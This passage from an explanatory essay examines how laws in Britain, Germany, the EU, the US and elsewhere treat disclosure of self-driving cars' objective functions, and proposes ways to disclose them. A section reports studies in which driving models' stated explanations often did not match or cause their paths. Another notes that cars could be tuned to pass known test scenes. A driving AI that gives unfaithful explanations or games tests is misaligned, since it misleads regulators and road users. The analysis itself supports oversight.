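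A notice can also require information in a form other than the one it exists in. This could help with a learned objective, which has no formula for officials to read. It is less clear whether a notice could require a company to run new simulations to measure how long its car waits at each level of risk. A company that buys its driving software from a supplier such as Wayve may not have the weights.

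Giving false safety information, or failing to provide required safety information, can lead to up to five years in prison. The maximum is 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a greater risk of a dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. Information is relevant to safety if it would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. A collision penalty would probably qualify. But withholding it is an offence only if a rule or notice required the company to provide it, so the company has no general duty to volunteer its weights.

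The public would learn much less. The transport secretary must keep a public register of authorisations that names the company responsible for each, and publish an annual report with conclusions about the vehicles' general performance. An authorisation must specify where and in what circumstances a vehicle can drive itself. The Act doesn't require the register or the report to include any part of the objective function.

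Most of this system isn't operating yet. The consultation on the draft principles closed on 9 September 2026. techUK wrote in October that the Department for Transport would analyse the responses, and that it expected a further consultation on the wider framework around the turn of the year. The government expects that framework to be in place in the second half of 2027. The Department's *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework*, an earlier call for evidence, asked for views on authorisation and data, so what an applicant must reveal about its software may still be undecided. Insurers also want access to vehicle data to settle claims, according to Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), but they mainly need to know whether a person or the software was driving.

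Driverless taxis have a separate permit scheme. The government put regulations for it before Parliament in April 2026, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026). After consultation, it widened them to let companies share more information with emergency responders. This should help a fire crew deal with a stopped taxi, but it doesn't concern how the taxi weighs delay against risk.

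### Germany and the EU settle some dilemmas

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If a vehicle can't avoid harming one of several legally protected interests, such as a person or property, it must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If danger to human lives is unavoidable, it may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics such as age or sex.

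This partial ranking would rule out an objective function that made the vehicle hit a pedestrian rather than a parked car. It doesn't settle the choice at the delivery van, because the vehicle can avoid the danger there by waiting.

German manufacturers must give the authorities a description of the system and a binding declaration that it meets the legal requirements. The vehicle's owner must store specified driving data, such as the vehicle's position and speed, and provide them to the federal motor authority on request. These data help investigators reconstruct what happened, but they don't include the objective function's weights that led to it.

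The EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles similarly bans weighing lives by personal characteristics. It also prohibits a vehicle from prioritising the protection of its occupants over that of people outside. In the earlier example of a car between a cyclist and a truck, this seems to rule out giving a risk to the occupant more weight than an equal risk to the cyclist. But the rule appears among the requirements for critical traffic situations, so it is less certain that it governs the small differences in clearance that make up most everyday driving.

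The EU regulation, unlike the British draft, also suggests a numerical limit. The indicative figure is one death per 10 million hours of operation, although manufacturers may use other measures if they can justify them. At an average of 40 km/h, that is 2.5 deaths per billion kilometres. The limit applies to the total risk and does not specify who may bear it or how much time the car may save in return.

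Manufacturers must document their safety concept for the approval authority, but may keep the most sensitive material on their own premises if they make it available for inspection. The authority can therefore examine details that it never publishes.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to requiring disclosure of the objective. Its rules for high-risk systems require technical documentation explaining what a system is designed to optimise and how much its parameters matter. As adopted, however, the Act doesn't apply these rules directly to vehicles, which have their own approval law. The European Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI used as a safety component. If the Commission copied the documentation requirement, manufacturers would have to describe their objectives to the authorities, though not necessarily to the public.

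### The UN regulation and the United States

The planned UN regulation on automated driving systems relies mainly on safety cases. The Department for Transport explains that a manufacturer would have to present structured claims, arguments and evidence that its system is free from unreasonable risk. The manufacturer would also need a safety management system and have to monitor and report on its vehicles in service. The general standard is that of a competent and careful human driver. In June 2026 the Department expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027, if countries adopted it.

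An assessor should learn from a good safety case which hazards the company considered and how it tested for them. The assessor could ask why the car passes a van instead of waiting. But the required evidence, as described, may not include an exchange rate between time and risk, and a car could meet the general standard with many different rates.

The US has no federal approval stage for self-driving software. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which don't determine how a car should weigh delay against risk. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance, but companies can ask the agency to keep parts of their reports confidential. NHTSA no longer asks companies to explain voluntarily how they handle conflicts between values.

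A recall can reveal more than a crash report because the manufacturer has to describe the safety defect. That is how the conditions under which Tesla's cars would roll through stop signs became public. But this requirement applies only after the company or the regulator has identified a defect. If a car legally passes cyclists with little clearance and nobody considers that a defect, the manufacturer won't have to explain the choice in a recall filing.

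States add their own rules. California requires permits and collision reports, and has required companies testing cars with safety drivers to report when the driver or the system ended automated driving. These reports can expose a pattern of failures, but they don't show whether a car drove cautiously because of the weights in its objective function or because its software misread the road.

### Advisory guidance in China and from ISO

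Under China's advisory 2025 ethics guidance for driving automation, developers should put people first and prioritize safety. To prioritize safety, someone must still decide how much risk is acceptable.

ISO 39003, published in 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization, is a voluntary standard on ethical considerations in the safety of autonomous vehicles. It lists matters for manufacturers to consider when they design a vehicle's decision-making, but gives no guidance on which outcomes the vehicle should choose. Two manufacturers could both follow it and reach opposite decisions in the same situation. It could still help outsiders if a manufacturer published how it addressed these matters, but the standard can't force it to.

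### What a company can still choose and keep confidential

Suppose two companies meet all these rules. The first penalizes a collision as much as one million seconds of delay, and the second as much as four million. If passing the van carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision, the first company's car passes when the expected wait is longer than 10 seconds, and the second's when it is longer than 40. If the expected wait is 20 seconds, only the first car passes. British assessors could reasonably find both cars careful and competent, and neither choice involves the dilemmas that German and EU law address.

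Companies can also choose how much room to give a cyclist beyond any legal minimum, how much discomfort to accept to reduce a small risk, which human drivers to copy and how raters should grade a hesitant car. They can divide risk unevenly between road users, within limits such as the EU's rule on people outside the vehicle or the draft British rule on disproportionate increases. The regulations leave most of these decisions to the company because the requirements apply to the resulting behaviour or total risk.

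None of the rules described here gives the public a general right to see the weights. In Britain, Parliament made it an offence for officials to disclose information they obtain through a notice, unless the company consents or another rule authorises the disclosure. A rule that authorises disclosure doesn't normally cover information that would harm someone's commercial interests if released, unless the rule says so or the official reasonably considers disclosure necessary for the rule's purpose. An official who learned that a car's objective function treats a collision as equal to one million seconds of delay could therefore be fined for telling the public.

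## What would have to be disclosed, and would outsiders understand it?

A company could publish its car's exchange rate voluntarily, or a legislature could require it to. But one number, such as a million seconds of delay per collision, would tell a cyclist little about how the car behaves near her. If engineers wrote the objective function by hand, a useful disclosure would contain:

- every term, with what it measures and whose delay, comfort or safety it counts
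- the units and weight of each term
- the thresholds and hard constraints, and what the car does if no plan satisfies them
- the time step, discount factor and planning horizon
- the reasons for each major choice

The time step and discount factor may look like technicalities, but either can change the trade-off, as the earlier van example showed.

A learned objective needs a different list:

- which recordings the developers kept or deleted, and why
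- the instructions they gave raters, including how many points to take off for each fault
- the standards of any critic that grades the driving
- changes to the reward between releases
- how the car behaves in a fixed set of test scenes

The test scenes matter most, because they show the combined effect of everything else on the list. They could include 20 versions of the delivery van scene that differ only in how long the van stays or how far away the cyclist is.

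### Recording what the system optimises

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a document called a reward report, which records what a system is optimising. The system's designers would keep updating it after release. According to *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), it would complement existing documents that describe a system's data and its trained model. A reward report has six sections, and the questions about the van are examples of what each could cover.

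| Section | What designers record | Question about the van |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, and when the reward applies | Which reward did the cars use in June? |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the measures inside and outside the reward, and known loopholes | Does delay to the queue count? |
| Institutional interface | Who has a stake, and how they can contest a decision | How can a cyclist complain about a close pass? |
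| Implementation | How they scaled the terms, and which data they filtered out | Why does a collision count as two million seconds? |
| Evaluation | Test results, and how far they apply to real use | How often did the car pass in simulation? |
| System maintenance | When they will review the report, and a log of changes | Has the car become less patient since the last release? |

Gilbert and colleagues also ask designers to list any measures they used to tune the system but left out of the reward. This would expose much of the trial and error that Knox and colleagues found in research on driving. Certain events, such as a safety measure crossing a set threshold, trigger an early review. Designers can also give a group of affected people the power to demand an audit.

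The published examples cover a chatbot, a game-playing system, content recommendation and traffic control, but no commercial driverless car. The template also doesn't include the rates at which a system trades one goal against another. A company could explain how it scaled every term without calculating how much delay its car would incur to avoid a collision.

### Defending how the car divides risk

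A company can fill in a reward report without showing that its choices are defensible. Menon and Alexander propose an ethics assurance case, which works like a safety case but argues that the car meets stated ethical requirements. The developers have to define the requirements, preserve their intent in the detailed design, show that the car satisfies them, and correct any later behaviour that violates them. If one requirement is that the car shouldn't endanger cyclists to save its passenger a few seconds, engineers might turn it into a minimum clearance and a minimum collision penalty, then test both after every update.

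UK law requires companies to reduce a system's overall risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Several designs can meet this requirement while dividing the risk differently, and Menon and Alexander point out that developers have had no standard way to record why they preferred one. They call a rule for balancing risks a risk profile. For example, developers might try to reduce every risk by the same amount or to the same level.

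Suppose a cyclist faces 6 units of risk and the car's occupant faces 2, and engineers can remove 2 units in total. Under the first profile, they remove one unit from each person, leaving the cyclist with 5 and the occupant with 1. Under the second, they remove both units from the cyclist, leaving the cyclist with 4 and the occupant with 2. The total is 6 either way, so a company that published only the total would hide how it had divided the reduction between them.

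Developers could also describe each risk by who is exposed to it, what causes it, and where and when the harm happens. A collision hurts people nearby at once, while a traffic jam can harm a patient by delaying an ambulance several streets away.

Menon and Alexander argue that a company that puts passengers' safety above pedestrians' should tell both groups, because people can't give informed consent to a risk they don't know about. Disclosure isn't sufficient for consent, though, because a cyclist who reads it still can't refuse the risk unless she stops cycling on those roads.

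Companies could involve people before the design is final. In one workshop method, designers and members of the public discuss how far a system may trade one value against another, and an interactive tool displays the priorities they settle on. The company can later use the same tool to show customers what the system prioritises. A pilot workshop suggested that taking part improves people's understanding, but this was only a first trial.

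### Different information for different people

A passenger, a cyclist and a crash investigator don't need the same information. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe a draft standard from the engineering association IEEE that defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. IEEE has since ratified the standard, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023). These are abbreviated versions of the draft levels for two of the groups:

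| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual describes how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recorder captures the surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual is an interactive simulation | A log stores sensor readings, commands and movements with their times |
| 3 | The robot can explain its last action | The log follows a standard format and includes major decisions |
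| 4 | The robot can answer "what would you do if…?" | The log includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Investigators also get tools to visualise the log |

A level 2 simulation would suit the van example, because passengers could change the length of the wait and see when the car passes. Certifiers at the higher levels may need the source code and details of where the training data came from.

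The public gets much less information. At the first level, a system has to make clear that it is autonomous, and later levels add warnings and information about the data it collects. A cyclist could learn that the car is driverless and recording her, but not how much delay it accepts to protect her.

A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one group. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to claim compliance without giving details, and want companies to state the level for every group. In 2021 they described levels 3 and 4 for users as beyond the state of the art. Language models can now easily produce the kind of answers required at those levels, but the standard also requires information to be honest and relevant to the causes of the behaviour.

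### A specimen disclosure for the delivery van

This made-up disclosure covers a car with a hand-written objective function.

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Choice covered | Waiting behind a stopped vehicle or crossing the centre line to pass it, where the limit is 30 mph or less |
| What counts | The passenger's delay in seconds, and the chance of a collision with anyone. Delay to traffic behind doesn't count |
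| Exchange rate | One collision counts as much as 3,000,000 seconds of delay. At an estimated risk of 1 in 100,000, the car passes if it expects to wait more than 30 seconds |
| Limits | The car never passes if the estimated risk is above 1 in 50,000 or if it would come within 1.5 metres of a cyclist |
| Horizon | The car counts up to 120 seconds of delay, without discounting |
| Accuracy | In tests, collisions with cyclists at night were twice as frequent as the software predicted |
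| Who bears the added risk | Oncoming cyclists 50%, people beside the stopped vehicle 30%, occupants 20% |
| Test scene | With a cyclist approaching and a 20-second wait, the car passed before the cyclist in 4% of 1,000 simulated runs |
| Change since last release | The collision penalty fell from 4,000,000 seconds to 3,000,000 |
| Reason for the change | Drivers stuck behind the car had begun to overtake both it and the stopped vehicle |
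| Responsibility | The head of safety approved the change. Anyone can contest it through the company's website |

The accuracy entry changes what the exchange rate means. At night, the software estimates the risk to cyclists at half its true level, so in effect it treats a collision with a cyclist as equal to 1,500,000 seconds of delay. It can also pass when the true risk is 1 in 25,000, twice the stated limit.

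Outsiders can challenge the company's reasons. Here, the company lowered the penalty because of what happened in the queue, but the objective function doesn't count delay to the queue. A critic could ask why the company didn't add a term for that delay, which would make the car pass sooner only when somebody was waiting behind it.

If the car learned its behaviour, the company may have no penalty to publish. It could instead report how long a wait has to be for the car to pass in half of the test runs, at several levels of oncoming traffic. It could also report how many points raters deduct for hesitation and for a close pass, and whether it deleted recordings of illegal passes.

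Few people would read even this much. A sentence for the general public might be: "Where the view is partly blocked, this car usually waits up to half a minute before passing a stopped vehicle."

### Can people learn an objective from examples?

Companies could also show people examples of the car's driving. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested how well this works with a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The car's objective function was a weighted sum of five terms: closeness to the other car, acceleration, deviation from its initial speed, turning, and distance from its goal. The weights made the car fairly assertive.

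The researchers had 21,216 traffic situations to choose from, each with one other car. Many reveal little, because a cautious car and an aggressive one drive alike on an empty road. The researchers used an algorithm to pick the situations that would best help a viewer infer the weights. For viewers assumed to reason perfectly, a single example was enough. In other versions, the researchers assumed that viewers can't tell similar paths apart, and the algorithm picked more examples.

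Participants watched the examples, then saw six new situations with four possible paths in each. They picked the path that best matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Their score was the confidence rating, made negative if they chose wrong. The first experiment recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. Two follow-up experiments kept 28 of 33 and 53 of 63 new recruits.

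The best version of the algorithm taught people significantly better than the one that assumed perfect reasoning (p = 0.025), but not significantly better than eight randomly chosen situations (p = 0.23). It significantly beat the random situations only when the researchers added examples to cover every type of manoeuvre, such as merging in front of another car and merging behind it (p = 0.049). Covering every type with randomly chosen examples did not produce a significant improvement (p = 0.159).

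This is modest evidence that carefully chosen examples help. Huang and colleagues didn't correct for multiple comparisons, and a p-value of 0.049 wouldn't be significant after the usual corrections. The participants also had to recognise a driving style, which is easier than estimating how much risk the car takes to save ten seconds.

The experiment shows more clearly that one-sided examples can mislead. People who had seen only one of two opposite manoeuvres tended to think the car always drove that way, and they predicted its behaviour less accurately than people who had seen neither. A company that shows its car waiting behind a van, for example in a promotional video, should therefore also show when it passes. Otherwise, viewers could become worse at predicting the car than if they had seen nothing.

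The order of information can matter too. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), people tried to guess what a warehouse robot was doing as it described its plan. When it gave the most informative steps first, 85% of the guesses were right after about two steps. But a plan for one job is easier to convey than an objective that applies to every street.

Explanations also serve different purposes for people inside and outside the car. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024), a review, suggests that passengers in a fully automated car may need them mainly for trust and comfort, while a driver who has to take over needs them for safety. An oncoming cyclist needs to know whether the car will pull out, however automated it is. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people overconfident in a system, so more explanation isn't always better.

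### Do a car's stated reasons match its driving?

Some newer driving models write a short explanation, such as "nudge left to pass the stopped van", before they produce a path. These explanations may be unreliable as disclosures, because an explanation could misdescribe the scene, the path could differ from the explanation, or the two could match for an unrelated reason.

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) checked 150 explanations from Alpamayo 1.5, a successor to Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1*. They judged 50 of them unreliable, mostly because they described something the images didn't support. The model's path followed 74 of the 100 reliable explanations, so 49% of all the explanations were both reliable and followed. Explanations for lane changes were reliable in only 16 of 42 cases, and those for yielding in 3 of 8. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so these figures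 don't estimate how often the model would fail on an ordinary trip.

Mismatches between the explanation and the path were a useful warning. When the explanation was reliable, 7 of the 26 paths that didn't follow it were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that did follow it. The researchers built a monitor that flags mismatches automatically. It caught most of the unsafe paths that didn't match their explanations, but it also raised many false alarms.

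*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) compared the direction a model stated with the side on which its path ended. The two matched in 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo 1.5, about the rate expected by chance, and in 187 of 202 for AutoVLA, another research model. The Alpamayo result may overstate the mismatch, because a car that moves slightly left within its lane still ends up on the right if the road bends that way. Yu and colleagues took the shape of the lane into account and found much better agreement.

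Even a perfect match between explanation and path wouldn't show that the explanation caused the path. Researchers test this by replacing the explanation and checking whether the path changes. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this with ORION, a model whose explanations and actions agreed well, and found that the text affected the predicted path but its meaning didn't. One of ORION's own explanations for braking shortened the path by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated over and over shortened it by 0.85 metres.

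AutoVLA shows a similar pattern. Deleting its explanation changed the path more than reversing the stated decision did, although its stated directions were usually right.

The findings on Alpamayo 1.5 conflict:

- Nguyen and colleagues found a strong effect. When they inserted text about a car ahead on an empty road, the simulated vehicle travelled 20 metres less in about six seconds.
- Manalu and colleagues found a moderate effect. Rewriting the decision moved the path 0.64 metres more than a harmless paraphrase did, about a fifth of the change from blanking out the cameras.
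- *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found no measurable effect. Explanations that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration led to nearly identical paths.

One possible cause is that Nguyen and colleagues used a simulator that looks unlike the model's real-world training data. The model may rely more on text when the images are unfamiliar, and the researchers treat their figures as upper bounds. The tests also used different texts and scenes, so they don't show how much the explanations matter on real roads.

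Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove objects named in the explanations. The new explanations no longer mentioned those objects, which is encouraging, but the path didn't always follow the new explanation. In one scene, the model first planned to "nudge right" because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, its explanation changed to nudging left for a different reason, but its path stayed about the same.

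Part of the problem is how developers build and train these models. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, notes that some models produce the text and the path from the same visual features, without making the path depend on the text. Long explanations are too slow to generate while driving. Training can also improve the driving but not the explanations. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, compared Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples. The paths often improved even when the explanations stayed the same or got worse.

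Foutter and colleagues rewarded a model for explanations that fit the scene, the path and each other. This raised their measure of faithfulness by 18% compared with training only on path accuracy. They acknowledge that a model could pass every such check and still choose its path in a way its explanations don't describe.

Companies should therefore not offer generated explanations in place of test results. Even a faithful explanation would leave out the trade-off. "Pass because the road is clear" omits how likely it must be that the road is clear before the car passes, and how long the car would otherwise have waited.

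### Trade secrets, gaming and updates

One reasonable objection to publishing a company's objective function is that the weights mean little without the rest of the system, especially its risk estimates. This is a reason to publish test results and known errors alongside the weights, as the specimen does, rather than keep the weights secret. Outsiders need both to tell a mistake from a deliberate choice.

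Disclosure could also help competitors. The specimen contains no code, network parameters or recordings, and a rival who copied its exchange rate would still need software that detects cyclists and predicts their movements. Rivals can already follow the cars and time how long they wait. The detailed instructions for raters and the rules for selecting data could help a competitor train a similar car, so a company has a better case for showing these only to a regulator.

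Other road users might also exploit what they learn. If pedestrians know that a car always stops for them, some will step out in front of it, and if drivers know that it always gives way, they may cut in. People can discover this by watching the cars, so secrecy offers only limited protection. Some changes in behaviour would be useful, since a cyclist who knows that the car may pull out can slow down in time.

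Exact triggers are riskier to disclose, because knowing the smallest movement that makes a car brake hard would help someone who wants to stop it and trap its passenger. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy is often a first line of defence in security, and *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) warns that inappropriate transparency can be harmful. A company could publish typical waiting times and clearances but give the exact triggers only to regulators and testers.

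Frequent software updates could make any disclosure out of date within weeks. To keep it current, a company can automatically rerun the same test scenes for every release and publish a new disclosure when the behaviour changes by more than a set amount. It should compare each release with the last published disclosure rather than with the previous release. Suppose a 10 cm change in the clearance from cyclists triggers a new disclosure. If the company compared only successive releases, ten updates could each cut the clearance by 9 cm, for a total of 90 cm, without triggering a new disclosure.

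### Publication, regulators or independent tests?

Each way of informing outsiders has a different weakness.

| Method | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Exchange rates, limits, changes and the reasons for them | The company can leave things out, and readers can't check the figures |
| Access for regulators | Weights, training data, instructions to raters and internal tests | The public has to trust the regulator's independence and expertise |
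| Independent testing | How long the car waits and how much room it leaves | Tests don't show the reasons or measure the risk of rare crashes |

Independent testers could check some of the specimen's figures cheaply. By putting the car behind a stopped van 100 times under the same conditions, they could estimate, to within about 10 percentage points, how often it passes the van. If it often passed when the expected wait was 15 seconds, although the company had said 30, then either the car had estimated a lower risk than in the disclosure's example or the disclosure was wrong.

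They couldn't check the collision risk in the same way. To confirm with 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 100,000 per pass, they would need about 300,000 passes without a collision. A regulator would have to examine the company's simulations and fleet records instead.

Testers should also keep some of their scenes secret. If the company knows every scene in advance, it can adjust the car to wait in those scenes and drive differently elsewhere.

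The three methods work best together. A regulator can check that the published exchange rate matches the software, testers can check that the car behaves as described, and cyclists can read the choice and challenge it. If a company will publish only one thing at first, it should be the car's behaviour in common situations, such as how long it waits behind a van and how closely it passes a cyclist. Outsiders can check this on a test track, and it reveals few secrets and works for both hand-written and learned objectives.
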